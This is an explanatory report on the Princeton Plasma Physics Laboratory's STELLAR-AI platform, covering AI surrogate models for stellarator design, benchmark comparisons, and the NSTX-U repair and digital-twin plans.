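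Another candidate is analyzing plasma stability, one of the main uses of M3D-C1. Zhu and colleagues describe a proposed quantum method for predicting whether small disturbances will grow. The method covers only the early, linear stage of an instability, so it would not replace M3D-C1's simulation of a sawtooth crash.

Zhu and colleagues expect about five more years of work on simplified models and small hardware tests before quantum routines start helping conventional plasma codes. DOE's schedule for the STELLAR-AI cluster is two to three years, so QPUs are unlikely to contribute much to PPPL's everyday simulations when the upgrade is new. Pennati and colleagues rank quantum computing as the least mature of the technologies they studied. They see its greatest potential in very dense matter and inertial fusion, which compresses a small fuel target, rather than in the magnetically confined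 plasmas of PPPL's main experiment.

PPPL could still start developing quantum algorithms early. Oak Ridge is also combining CPUs, GPUs and QPUs, and its software can simulate a quantum processor on conventional chips without the noise, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL, NVIDIA, HPE advance quantum computing, AI and HPC for science* (2025). This is an inexpensive way to test small algorithms, but each extra qubit doubles the memory needed for a full simulation. GPUs and better software are far more likely to deliver the shorter fusion simulations that PPPL promises.

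### Who the partners are

In its January release, PPPL named three partners with a direct part in building or running the platform:

- NVIDIA is to tune several fusion codes for its hardware.
- Microsoft is to link the platform to Azure, its cloud computing service.
- Princeton University is to help with operations, provide research software engineers (specialists who write and maintain scientific programs) and train users.

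Princeton University manages PPPL for DOE, which extended the university's contract by five years in August 2026 (Princeton University, 2026). The following month, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) described STELLAR-AI as "operated with support from Princeton University".

Cloud computing would let PPPL rent extra processors when its own are busy. Renting works best for independent jobs, such as hundreds of simulations that produce training data for a surrogate. Splitting one large XGC run between Princeton and a distant data centre would work much less well, because the processors would have to exchange data over a long-distance connection at every step. Microsoft has also offered access to other companies' quantum processors through Azure, so PPPL might not need to install one, though it has not announced such an arrangement.

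The other research partners are MIT, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which runs Britain's national fusion laboratory and the SUNRISE supercomputer. PPPL also named four companies. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building the SPARC tokamak, and General Atomics runs DIII-D. According to the Department of Energy's June roadmap, Type One Energy plans to build a stellarator called Infinity One at a former coal plant in Tennessee, and Realta Fusion is developing a magnetic mirror. A mirror holds plasma in a straight cylinder, with stronger magnetic fields at the ends to push particles back.

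These different machines need different software. TRANSP assumes a symmetrical ring of plasma, so it would be the wrong tool for Realta's straight machine and for a stellarator. One PPPL group develops Gkeyll, which researchers use for both tokamaks and mirrors, and other groups search for good stellarator designs with SIMSOPT and STELLOPT. If NVIDIA tunes only the codes for tokamaks, Type One and Realta will benefit much less from the new GPUs.

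IBM's role is unclear. DOE names IBM beside NVIDIA as a leader of the project in both editions of the roadmap, but PPPL did not name IBM as a partner in January. There is no known public explanation. IBM may have left the project, or it may be involved only in the cluster and not in the wider platform. The June roadmap doesn't show which, because its wording may be left over from the October edition. IBM also builds quantum computers and would be an obvious supplier of QPUs, but that is only a guess.

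### Traverse, Stellar and the missing specifications

STELLAR-AI is easy to confuse with Stellar, the older cluster PPPL announced in 2020. DOE expects PPPL to upgrade Stellar with GPUs. Traverse, an even older supercomputer, opened on September 30, 2019, with a ceremony at Princeton's High-Performance Computing Research Center, according to Princeton University's *Princeton’s new supercomputer, Traverse, to accelerate scientific discovery in fusion research* (2019).

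PPPL describes both Traverse and Stellar as petaflop computers, meaning they can perform on the order of a quadrillion calculations per second. That is enough for everyday research, but a run like XGC's ITER simulation needs a much more powerful computer.

PPPL does not appear to have published the number or models of STELLAR-AI's CPUs, GPUs and QPUs, or the platform's speed, memory or installation date. Its location is also unconfirmed. If the new GPUs are to work closely with Stellar's existing processors, PPPL will probably put them in the same building, but some of the platform could be in Microsoft's data centres.

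Without a GPU count, it is hard to judge what PPPL can do with the cluster. A handful of GPUs is enough to train many surrogate models, but a foundation model could need hundreds or thousands. The mix of processors matters too, because a GPU-heavy cluster would be excellent for AI training but would do little for older codes that have not been adapted to GPUs.

PPPL has also not published access rules or a list of users. Companies sharing the cluster may want to keep their reactor designs secret, while academic researchers usually want to publish their results. PPPL will have to decide how to handle confidentiality, whether companies pay for computing time, and whose work waits when an experiment needs the cluster immediately. Until it does, outside researchers cannot plan work around STELLAR-AI.

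### The scale of other DOE systems

At Argonne, NVIDIA and the software company Oracle are working with DOE on Equinox, one of the department's newest AI systems, which is to have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. A larger system, Solstice, is to have 100,000. According to Database Trends and Applications' *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on U.S. Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer*, the partners expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026.

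Oak Ridge's Lux is a firmer comparison because it is already running. DOE opened it in November 2026 as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, and fusion is among its intended uses (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). It uses AMD CPUs and GPUs and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the chip maker and DOE. Lux gives fusion researchers a new DOE machine for AI work while PPPL's upgrade is still in progress.

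Comparing these systems by their advertised speeds can be misleading. NVIDIA gives Equinox and Solstice a combined "AI performance" of 2,200 exaflops, or 20 petaflops per GPU. By that measure, two of these GPUs would be faster than the whole of Titan. But AI performance counts calculations on numbers with very few digits, which are often good enough for neural networks. Simulation codes commonly need about 16 significant digits, and a GPU performs far fewer of those calculations per second. The TOP500 ranking is based on these more precise calculations, so it is a better guide to how a machine would run XGC or M3D-C1. Since PPPL wants STELLAR-AI for both simulation and AI training, it would need to publish both speeds.

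## Using AI to speed up stellarator design

StellFoundry is one of the two projects PPPL named as uses of STELLAR-AI. It has about 30 researchers at 10 organisations, including PPPL, the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories and the California Institute of Technology. DOE funds it through Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC), a programme in which physicists and computing specialists work on problems together. StellFoundry has so far done its published work on other computers, so its results are evidence of what AI can do for stellarator design but not of how well STELLAR-AI works. By February 2025, eleven months before PPPL announced the platform, members of the team had published a study based on more than 200,000 turbulence simulations.

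The project aims to bring simulations with different levels of detail into the design process, according to *StellFoundry*, a conference poster by Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues. Stellarators suit this approach because their external magnets largely control the plasma, so designers can develop new ideas cheaply by theory and computation. But the shape of the magnets also strongly limits how well the plasma can perform, and physicists and engineers cannot work separately. Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues make both points in *Overview of Stellarator Physics and Engineering Simulation and Modeling* and call completing an initial pilot plant design by 2028 an "ambitious goal".

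### From a plasma shape to a power plant

Stellarator designers usually begin with the outer surface of the plasma and leave the magnets for later. They describe the surface as a sum of waves:

$$R=\sum_{m,n}R_{mn}\cos(m\theta-Nn\phi),\qquad Z=\sum_{m,n}Z_{mn}\sin(m\theta-Nn\phi)$$

Here $R$ is the distance from the machine's central axis and $Z$ is the height. The angle $\theta$ runs the short way around the plasma and $\phi$ runs the long way. $N$ is the number of identical sections in the ring. A plain doughnut needs only three of the coefficients $R_{mn}$ and $Z_{mn}$. *ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 for each stellarator.

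A code such as VMEC or DESC then calculates the magnetic field inside the surface. It looks for a field $\mathbf{B}$ whose force on the plasma balances the outward push of the pressure $p$:

$$\frac{1}{\mu_0}(\nabla\times\mathbf{B})\times\mathbf{B}=\nabla p$$

The constant $\mu_0$ relates magnetic fields to electric currents. The designer examines the resulting field, adjusts the coefficients and repeats the calculation until the field has the right properties.

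The next step is to find magnets that can produce this field. A field that varies over short distances needs magnets close to the plasma, often with tight bends, but a power plant also has to fit a wall, a neutron shield and a tritium-breeding blanket in between. Wendelstein 7-X, the German stellarator, needed magnets accurate to millimetres. Cadena and colleagues also cite the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a PPPL project cancelled after cost and schedule overruns.

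Designers then have to check how the plasma would behave. Even without a driven current, its pressure can make it unstable, and turbulence can let out too much heat. The plasma can also lose fast particles. Fusion produces helium nuclei with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy, which need to stay in the plasma for about a tenth of a second to pass that energy on. In *Generative modeling for fusion*, Padidar, Huang and colleagues (2026) regard losses of about 10% or less as good. Calculating these losses for one design takes them 12 to 55 minutes, because the computer has to follow thousands of particles along chaotic paths.

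Engineers also need to know where the exhaust will land, and whether the neutrons will breed enough tritium in the blanket to keep the plant supplied without overheating the superconducting magnets behind it.

A problem found at this late stage can undo much of the earlier work. If the magnets would get too hot, for example, a thicker shield would protect them but also push them further from the plasma, where they could no longer reproduce the finer details of the field. The designer would then have to choose a smoother plasma shape and repeat the checks on stability, turbulence and fast particles, because the earlier results were for a different shape.

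Improving one kind of confinement can also damage another. *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization*, a September 2026 paper from the StellFoundry team, describes reshaping a stellarator to reduce turbulence at one position. The heat flow fell by 25–50% across the plasma, but the effective ripple, a measure of how readily particles drift out even without turbulence, rose from less than 0.001% to as much as 2.4%. The design value for Wendelstein 7-X is about 1%. The team had not set the optimiser to limit the leakage this ripple causes.

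Designers have traditionally kept the work manageable with proxies, simple formulas that stand in for slow calculations, but some are unreliable. A common proxy for fast-particle losses, for example, correlates only weakly with directly calculated losses.

Landreman, Czekanski and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian optimization of stellarator alpha-particle confinement using data-informed parameter spaces*, ran the direct calculation inside the design loop instead. They first condensed a library of existing shapes into a small set of variables, because this kind of search becomes very slow with many variables. They then scored each design by how long it took to lose a set share of its fast particles. Bad designs reach that point quickly, which leaves most of the computing time for good ones. The five designs they present hold fast particles well, even though their fields depart clearly from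 the symmetric patterns that score well on the usual proxies. Designers who rely on those proxies may therefore be rejecting good stellarators.

### Making separate codes run together

One way to shorten the cycle is to couple the codes, so that each passes its results to the next without a physicist converting files. StellFoundry has codes for stability, turbulence, fast particles, plasma heating, neutrons and wall erosion. According to the poster by Churchill and colleagues, the tools for coupling them on supercomputers are still in development.

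T3D and GX, two codes that already run together, are a good example. T3D calculates how the temperature of a stellarator plasma settles over time. For this it needs the amount of heat that turbulence carries outwards, which GX can calculate for a given temperature gradient. T3D sends GX the current gradient, receives the heat flow, updates the temperature and repeats the exchange. It also uses the change in heat flow that a slightly different gradient would cause, so each position in the plasma takes two GX runs per round.

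In the StellFoundry team's test, there were eight positions and 31 rounds:

$$8\times2\times31=496\ \text{GX runs}$$

These took about three hours on 16 GPUs. The 16 runs in each round could happen at the same time, but the next round depended on their results, so a 17th GPU would probably have been mostly idle.

Reconciling the physics in different codes is harder than moving data between them, and the team lists incompatible equations and assumptions among its difficulties. VMEC, for instance, assumes that magnetic surfaces nest inside one another. Another code, SPEC, can also represent fields in which some of these surfaces have broken up. If a physicist passed such a field to a program that requires nested surfaces, the program might fail or, worse, return a plausible wrong answer.

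A coupled calculation can also leave out important connections. In the T3D test, the team held the magnetic field, density and electron temperature fixed while the ions heated up. In a real plasma, all of these would change together.

Other groups are working on the same gap. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Driftless Star* (2026), a project description from July, describes the lack of an integrated tool for stellarator design as an unsolved problem. IPAM (2026), a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, hosted a programme on multi-fidelity methods for fusion from March to June 2026. These methods use fast approximations for most calculations and run computationally demanding codes only when needed. The programme brought together specialists in detailed simulation and in surrogates, who have traditionally worked separately.

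### Training a turbulence surrogate

StellFoundry's other remedy is to replace the slow steps with surrogates. Its turbulence surrogate, which stands in for GX, comes from Landreman, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How does ion temperature gradient turbulence depend on magnetic geometry?*

The researchers started with 23,577 plasma shapes. Some were simple twisted ellipses, some came from QUASR, a public database of stellarator designs, and others were random shapes with proportions similar to those of past stellarators. Including unpromising shapes is useful because an optimiser may pass through many bad designs before it reaches a good one.

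From these shapes, Landreman and colleagues selected 100,705 thin tubes of plasma and ran GX twice on each. The first run used the same temperature and density gradients for every tube, and the second used random gradients. Even with identical gradients, the heat flow varied by more than a factor of 10,000 between tubes, so a better shape could greatly reduce the heat flow.

The neural network receives seven magnetic quantities, such as the field strength, at about a hundred points along a tube, together with the two gradients. It predicts the average heat flow carried by the ions. Sliding the whole magnetic pattern along the tube doesn't change this average, so Landreman and colleagues chose a convolutional network, which can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. They trained 443 versions and kept the best 100. The surrogate's prediction is the average of these networks' outputs, and a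 wide spread among them suggests that the prediction may be unreliable.

To check the surrogate, they compared its answers with 9,785 GX simulations that they had held back from training. It achieved an $R^2$ of 0.989, where

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logarithm of the heat flow from GX, $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y_i$ over the test cases. A perfect surrogate would score 1. A score of 0.989 means the typical error is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the data. This is very good, but the data cover such a wide range that individual predictions can still be noticeably wrong. The test cases also came from the same collection of shapes as the training data, so the score doesn't show how accurate the surrogate is on unfamiliar designs.

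In the design loop, DESC calculates the field for a new shape and the surrogate estimates the turbulence. The surrogate also estimates how the heat flow would change if each coefficient of the shape changed slightly, and the optimiser uses this slope to decide how to alter the surface. Estimating the slope with GX would take extra simulations, and their results are noisy.

The speed let the StellFoundry team correct their choice of target. When they ran their first low-turbulence designs through T3D, the plasma hardly got any hotter. They had reduced the heat flow at a fixed temperature gradient, but in a real plasma the gradient tends to steepen until turbulence rises sharply, then stay near that point. To get a hotter centre, the designer has to raise this critical gradient.

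Each step of the optimisation required 72 estimates to find the critical gradient, because the team tested eight gradients at each of nine positions. With the surrogate, the whole process still took about ten minutes. The optimisation raised the critical gradient by 35–70%, and the team checked the finished shape with GX.

### What the speed-ups include

PPPL predicts that surrogates will reduce some StellFoundry calculations from days to milliseconds. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so this would be a speed-up of roughly 100 million times. The turbulence surrogate takes about a millisecond if it uses a single network, but the GX simulation it replaces takes only minutes.

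The gains also shrink when the surrogate is only one part of a larger task:

| Task | Full code | Surrogate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turbulence estimate, one network | About 7 minutes | 0.001 seconds | 400,000 |
| One turbulence estimate, 100 networks | About 7 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 4,000 |
| Optimising a shape for turbulence at one position | 12 hours | Under 10 minutes | 72 |
| Temperature calculation with T3D | 3 hours on 16 GPUs | 4 minutes on 1 GPU | 45 |

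The optimisation speeds up by a factor of only 72, probably because DESC still has to calculate a new magnetic field at every step. The T3D run finishes 45 times faster and needs far fewer processors, so it uses about 720 times less GPU time. The reduction in GPU time may be the more useful figure for a laboratory with a limited number of GPUs.

At the maximum speed-up of 100 million times that DOE's roadmap cites for the Livermore surrogate, a three-hour simulation would take

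$$\frac{3\times3{,}600\ \text{seconds}}{100{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0001\ \text{seconds}$$

or about a tenth of a millisecond. The figures match those in a paper by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Latent Space Mapping*, which describes a surrogate for exhaust in the KSTAR tokamak. The surrogate replaces UEDGE, a code that takes several hours to calculate the plasma conditions at the edge and on the divertor. UEDGE does not simulate the turbulence itself, because the user supplies the strength of the mixing.

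On the control computers at KSTAR and General Atomics, the surrogate answered in about 0.2 milliseconds. That is about 100 million times faster than a simulation that takes five or six hours, and closer to 50 million times faster than a three-hour run. Part of the gain came from converting the first version, which took 90 milliseconds, from Python to C. The C version was more than 300 times faster, though the two ran on different processors. The surrogate's typical errors ranged from about 3% to 16%, depending on the quantity.

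These figures cover only queries. The Livermore team also needed 70,659 successful UEDGE simulations for training and initial tests. At three hours each, they would take 24 years to run one after another. About a third of the simulations the team launched never reached a solution, which added to the computing time.

The 200,000 GX simulations used to build the turbulence surrogate took roughly 22,000 GPU-hours by estimate, while training and selecting the networks took fewer than 600. Each T3D run with the surrogate saves nearly 48 GPU-hours, so it would take around 470 runs to save as much GPU time as building the surrogate used. That is a lot for one experiment but not for a design project, in which an optimiser may examine hundreds of shapes. Landreman and colleagues have also released their data, so other groups can train models without repeating the simulations.

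Producing data on fast particles takes a similar amount of computing. Padidar and colleagues used about 25,000 GPU-hours and 500,000 CPU-hours to produce a public dataset covering 180,000 stellarator fields. At Oak Ridge, Cianciosa (2026) is trying to avoid this computation by training a network directly on the equations for the magnetic field. Each training step measures how badly the network's solution violates the equations and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This could save a great deal of computing, but the work is still at an early stage.

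### When a surrogate is wrong

An optimiser can make a surrogate's errors worse because it searches for the best score, whether or not that score is correct. If the surrogate wrongly predicts very low turbulence for an unusual shape, the optimiser will favour that shape.

The StellFoundry team used Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI that can write and run programs, to look for better ways of setting up the optimisation. Codex built a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best attempts from each generation, then combines and alters them to make the next. It completed 758 optimisations in about 72 hours on four GPUs.

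The highest-scoring design was a false optimum. At two positions, the surrogate predicted almost no turbulence even at the steepest gradient the team tried. The 100 networks' predictions varied widely there, and one of the magnetic quantities was far larger than at neighbouring positions. Most likely, the surrogate's training data did not include this kind of field. The design also failed a basic test because its magnetic surfaces did not nest properly, and GX might have failed on it too.

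The scoring formula had no penalty for broken surfaces, so the genetic algorithm kept faulty designs and bred new ones from them. A better search might therefore have found better stellarators. Among the designs that passed the checks, the temperature at the centre rose by a median of about 20% and a maximum of about 44%. Earlier researchers, who ran GX itself inside the loop but could test only one magnetic surface, had gained about 10%.

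The team then ran T3D on the best valid design with both the surrogate and GX. The final temperatures agreed reasonably well, although the surrogate's heat flow was about 10% lower at the innermost position. At the start of the run, the surrogate's heat flow was much too high, at about 0.1 in the team's units compared with less than one millionth from GX. This was partly because the training had treated all very small values as the same. Retraining without doing so improved the low values but made others slightly worse. The error had little effect on the final result because the calculation settled to nearly the same state, but it could matter in a study of how a plasma heats up.

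Penalising the optimiser whenever the networks disagree could reduce the risk, as could having it call GX for those cases and add the results to the training data. Neither would eliminate the risk, since 100 networks trained on the same simulations can all make the same mistake. The full code still has to be run on the final design.

A surrogate can sometimes work outside its training data. The Livermore team trained its surrogate on simulations of KSTAR with a carbon divertor and carbon impurities. In December 2024, the team tested it on the real machine, which by then had a tungsten divertor, and used nitrogen to cool the exhaust. One input also malfunctioned and always read zero. Even so, the controller cooled the plasma in front of the divertor on its first attempt, and separate measurements confirmed the change. Later in the same discharge, the controller failed to bring the heat back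 up, probably because too much nitrogen had built up.

The success is encouraging, but a controller has an easier task than a designer. It can keep adding gas until the predicted heat falls to the target, so a surrogate that correctly predicts whether the heat will rise or fall may be good enough even if its values are wrong. A designer choosing between two similar stellarators needs accurate values.

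The turbulence surrogate would benefit from more training data and more realistic data. Its training runs simplify the electrons, so it may favour designs that are not the best for a real reactor. A GX run with a full treatment of electrons takes about ten times as much computing time. The StellFoundry team estimates that repeating its dataset this way, with longer simulations and a wider range of inputs, could take some 200 million node-hours on an exascale computer, which is more than two years on a machine with 10,000 nodes. The team will have to choose its simulations much more carefully, which is another reason to run GX mainly where the existing surrogate is uncertain.

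### Comparing methods with ConStellaration

Design methods are hard to compare when every group chooses its own shapes and targets. In 2025, Cadena and colleagues at the German company Proxima Fusion released ConStellaration, a common set of data and problems. It contains about 158,000 plasma shapes with their magnetic fields and measures of quality. All are roughly quasi-isodynamic, meaning that lines of equal field strength close the short way around the plasma. Ideally, the plasma then carries no net current.

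The benchmark consists of three problems. The first is to find the least stretched cross-section that meets limits on properties such as aspect ratio and the twist of the field. The second is to find a field that simple magnets can produce. The third is to find the best compromises between simple magnets and a compact machine, with added limits on stability and turbulence.

For the first two problems, Cadena and colleagues tested three conventional optimisers. Only one, ALM-NGOpt, found shapes that met all the requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.969 on the first problem and 0.431 on the second. Another optimiser reached the same stretch of 1.27 on the first problem but missed the limits by about 95%. However, ALM-NGOpt ran on 96 virtual processors for 18 hours on the first problem and 34 on the second, while the others ran on four for about 40 hours. ALM-NGOpt had 10 to 20 times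 as much processor time, so it may not be the better algorithm.

The results for the third problem show how much a compact machine costs in magnet complexity:

| Aspect ratio (lower is more compact) | Magnet simplicity (higher is easier) |
|---|---|
| 6.02 | 2.98 |
| 7.93 | 5.60 |
| 9.98 | 8.45 |
| 11.9 | 11.1 |

The most compact of these designs still missed the limits by about 10%, so the true cost at that size may be higher.

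Cadena and colleagues also used machine learning to propose new shapes. Even after they relaxed the requirements, only 41 shapes in the dataset qualified for the first problem and 52 for the second. They trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a shape would qualify, then sampled new shapes where that chance was high. Checks with the full field code confirmed that the method had found regions containing valid designs.

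A design with a high score is still far from a workable power plant, because the dataset does not include magnets and the benchmark uses proxies for magnet simplicity, stability and turbulence. Padidar and colleagues have since filled one gap by taking shapes from ConStellaration and other collections, adding plasma pressure to many of them and tracing fast particles. Their AI models can generate varied designs with good confinement, but the team describes generating designs unlike those in the training data as an important problem for future work.

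### Neutrons and Thea Energy's Helios

Surrogates can also help with the engineering checks at the end of the design sequence. In *Stellarator Design Exploration Using Symbolic-Regression Neutronics Surrogates*, Miralles-Dolz, Churchill and colleagues built fast models of tritium breeding and nuclear heating from detailed three-dimensional simulations. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data and which Chang and colleagues also applied to ITER's exhaust. Engineers can inspect a formula more easily than a neural network, and they can use its fast estimates to rule out unsuitable designs before running a full neutron calculation.

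Thea Energy, a New Jersey company, is using surrogates in its work on Helios, a planned stellarator power plant. Its partners are PPPL, Argonne, NVIDIA and the engineering software company Synopsys. John Tramm, a computational scientist at Argonne, said the partners were launching a GPU-based platform for simulating neutrons. The results would train surrogates for the design of the blanket. These surrogates would feed into a digital twin of Helios and give engineers rapid feedback.

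Helios does not exist yet, so its twin has no measurements to update it and is for now a linked set of models of a design. It could still be valuable, because the thickness of the blanket affects how far the magnets must be from the plasma. A quick estimate of tritium breeding and heating could reveal a conflict before Thea's engineers have settled the shape of the blanket or the magnets.

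## The connection to the NSTX-U experiment and its digital twin

Thea Energy has no machine to supply its twin with data, and for now PPPL has the same problem. NSTX-U ran for ten weeks in 2016 before it broke down, and PPPL has been repairing it since. Even so, the other project PPPL named for STELLAR-AI is a digital twin of NSTX-U. PPPL also wants to link the platform's computers to the machine so that physicists can analyse data "as experiments occur".

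### Between pulses and within them

PPPL designed NSTX-U for pulses of up to about five seconds, after which the magnets need many minutes to cool. Computers can help during the pulse or while the magnets cool, but the two uses have very different requirements.

Between plasmas, physicists work out what the last one did and choose settings for the next. A cluster has time to load the measurements, run some surrogate models or a short simulation, and send back the results. If they are a minute late, the operators can wait or carry on without them.

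During a pulse, control software has to read the sensors, choose a response and adjust the heating or the magnets before the plasma changes again. Laboratories usually run this software on dedicated computers beside the tokamak, because sending data over long distances can take too long. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. That is half of a typical 20-millisecond cycle in the AI control software that PPPL and Princeton have tested, though the delay would be negligible between pulses.

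PPPL has described using STELLAR-AI to analyze NSTX-U experiments, not to control them. It is unclear whether some results would arrive during a pulse, because an "experiment" could mean one pulse or a whole day of them. But a physicist could do little with results during a five-second pulse, so the main benefit would come between pulses. PPPL has not published how fast the link would be or which measurements it would carry.

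The NSTX-U team discussed possible uses at a brainstorming session in December 2024. In the notes (PPPL, 2024), one suggestion is software that labels the events in each pulse, and another is to work out why a plasma "fizzled" and plan the next attempt. Mate Lampert, a physicist, proposed using AI to detect faulty sensors, because researchers often discover a fault days or weeks later, after losing good data. Fault detection may be the easiest to get working, since the software only has to recognise an abnormal signal, which doesn't require an accurate simulation of the plasma.

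Getting the data out of storage could be harder than analysing them. Michael Churchill told the meeting that MDSplus, a system that fusion laboratories use to store measurements, is a poor format for AI. A General Atomics researcher added that careless bulk requests for training data can crash the MDSplus server at DIII-D. The team there has made a separate copy of the data for fast access to many pulses. If PPPL's storage can't supply data to its GPUs fast enough, adding more GPUs won't help much.

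### Ten years of repairs

NSTX-U is the successor to NSTX, an earlier spherical tokamak at PPPL. *Status and Plans for NSTX-U Recovery* (Menard, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2017) reports that it did well in its short run. The plasma quickly reached H-mode, a state in which its edge holds heat unusually well, and the machine beat NSTX's records for pulse length and magnetic field. Neutral beams heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it, and the team brought a second one into service, giving the machine a total of 12 megawatts of beam power. Several technical failures, including a failed magnet coil, ended the run in July 2016.

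PPPL then reviewed the whole machine and found much more to fix than one coil. In *Status and Plans for the NSTX-U Recovery Project*, Menard, Gerhardt and Feder listed eight main jobs. The team had to redesign six inner magnet coils, the structures at the top and bottom of the machine, and some of the parts that face the plasma. It also had to improve the shielding and reassemble the machine with better alignment. Gerhardt reported in *NSTX-U Recovery Project Progress Towards First Plasma* (2021) that the project moved from design to fabrication and installation in early 2020.

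The project adopted a new schedule in December 2022, with completion due by December 2026. Micheletti (2023) reported in *NSTX-U Project* that the work was 77% complete by May 2023 and that the schedule had 17 months to spare, which implies a working target of about July 2025. The main risk was the central magnet bundle, which depended on a long chain of suppliers. A Finnish company made the copper conductors, American companies drilled, machined and welded them, and Elytt Energy in Bilbao assembled the bundle.

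The bundle reached PPPL on June 3, 2026, about eleven months after that working target. It weighs 23,000 pounds (about 10 tonnes) and is about 20 feet (6 metres) long, according to Princeton University's *Delivery of magnet bundle to Princeton Plasma Physics Lab* (2026). It fills the narrow hole in the middle of the plasma and contains parts of two magnet systems. One produces most of the field that confines the plasma, and the other produces a changing field that drives a current through the plasma, much as one coil of a transformer drives a current in another.

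Nuclear News' *NSTX-U magnet bundle is delivered to PPPL and prepared for installation* (2026) describes the work that remained after the delivery. Engineers will lower a casing covered with carbon tiles over the bundle, lift both over a wall with a crane and lower them into the machine through the top. They will then attach 72 flexible connectors for the power supply, fit cooling hoses and more tiles, and install a system that bakes impurities out of the components. Finally, they have to test all the systems together.

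In January 2026, PPPL expected NSTX-U to start that year. The machine's status page, NSTX-U (2026), listed it as offline in April. By June, PPPL expected experiments to begin in 2027, which appears to be the latest public date. The delay may be only a few months, especially if "start" in January meant the first tests rather than the first experiments. In August, Princeton University still described what NSTX-U "is designed to be" and did not mention a restart.

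### What PPPL can do before the restart

PPPL cannot test the live link under real conditions until NSTX-U makes plasma. The team could practise by sending stored measurements from 2016 through it, but those won't include the new sensor faults and timing problems of a restart. Under DOE's schedule, PPPL could complete STELLAR-AI's new hardware as late as mid-2029, so the computers may well delay the link more than NSTX-U does.

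The twin is affected more, because its builders need measurements to find out where it is wrong. Data from 2016 are of some use, but they come from a machine with different inner coils and less accurate alignment. PPPL also has years of data from the original NSTX. At the 2024 meeting, Dave Smith suggested testing how well a foundation model trained on NSTX data adapts to NSTX-U. Researchers will face the same problem on a larger scale when they try to apply models from today's tokamaks to ITER.

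The repair also gives engineers a chance to measure the machine's real parts for the twin, which is much easier while the machine is open. These measurements matter because no machine exactly matches its drawings, and small errors in the position of a coil can distort the magnetic field. Participants at the meeting spoke of a "window of opportunity" and warned that nobody makes such measurements unless someone asks for them. Measuring is becoming harder as engineers put the machine back together. PPPL has not published a list of the measurements, if any, that its engineers took for the twin.

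PPPL can also build on existing software. *Self-consistent equilibrium and transport simulations for NSTX-U plasmas* describes COTSIM, a simulator that can run faster than the plasma evolves, and lists digital twins among its possible uses. COTSIM uses one surrogate to estimate how the neutral beams heat the plasma and another to estimate how quickly turbulence lets heat, particles and rotation leak away. The developers trained both specifically for NSTX-U and found strong agreement between COTSIM and TRANSP, PPPL's slower code. But TRANSP is also a simulation, so the agreement does not show how well either program matches a real plasma.

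Such tools have been hard to keep in use. The meeting notes list 17 AI projects for NSTX and NSTX-U, including surrogate models for neutral beams, radio-wave heating and heat on the divertor. Some were unfinished, and many were uncoordinated and stopped when students or collaborators left. A shared platform with permanent software engineers could help such projects last, perhaps more than faster processors would.

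One participant proposed starting with "something smaller, concrete" rather than a twin of everything. This seems sensible, since DOE's roadmap puts the digital twin of a whole facility five to ten years away, and a twin of the divertor or the magnets could be useful much sooner.

### How a fusion twin works

PPPL has not published a design for the NSTX-U twin, but its researchers have explained their general approach. In *A Vision for Simulation-based, Multi-fidelity Digital Twins in Fusion Energy*, Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues propose combining simulations that cover different physics at different levels of detail. For example, a fast, rough model might run after every pulse, while a slower one checks the most important cases.

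The process begins with measurements of the plasma, which physicists make indirectly because no thermometer can survive in its core. They work out the temperature from laser light scattered by the plasma or from microwaves emitted by its electrons. Magnetic sensors record the field outside the plasma. The twin's software has to line up these signals in time and discard any from broken instruments.

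Surrogates then estimate what the sensors cannot measure directly, such as the magnetic field deep inside the plasma or the heat landing on each part of the wall. One example, from Churchill and colleagues, is a surrogate for HEAT, a code that calculates the heat load on SPARC's divertor. For a fixed divertor design, the surrogate predicts the load in as much detail as an engineering drawing. It could already serve as a twin of one subsystem if its operators keep correcting it with data from the machine.

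The correction is the hardest step, because the model and the measurements will disagree and either could be wrong. Churchill and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference, which weighs them by how uncertain they are:

$$p(x\mid d)\propto p(d\mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plasma and $d$ is the data. The last term, $p(x)$, is how likely each state seemed before the measurement, and $p(d\mid x)$ is how likely the measurement would be if the plasma were in that state.

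Suppose the model predicts a temperature of 10 million degrees, give or take 1 million, and a laser measurement gives 12 million, give or take half a million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate in millions of degrees is

$$\frac{10/1^2+12/0.5^2}{1/1^2+1/0.5^2}=11.6$$

with an uncertainty of about 0.45. The result is closer to the measurement because the measurement is more precise. If the twin is 2 million degrees too low after every pulse, however, averaging is the wrong remedy, and someone has to find out whether the model is missing some physics or the laser system needs recalibrating.

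A real plasma has many unknown quantities that affect several instruments at once, so the calculation is much slower than this. Churchill and colleagues propose speeding it up with simulation-based inference. Researchers simulate many possible plasmas, calculate what the instruments would record for each, and train a neural network to estimate the plasma's properties from the readings. Most of the computing happens in advance, so the network can then produce an estimate quickly, along with its uncertainty. That uncertainty may be too small if the simulations leave out something important.

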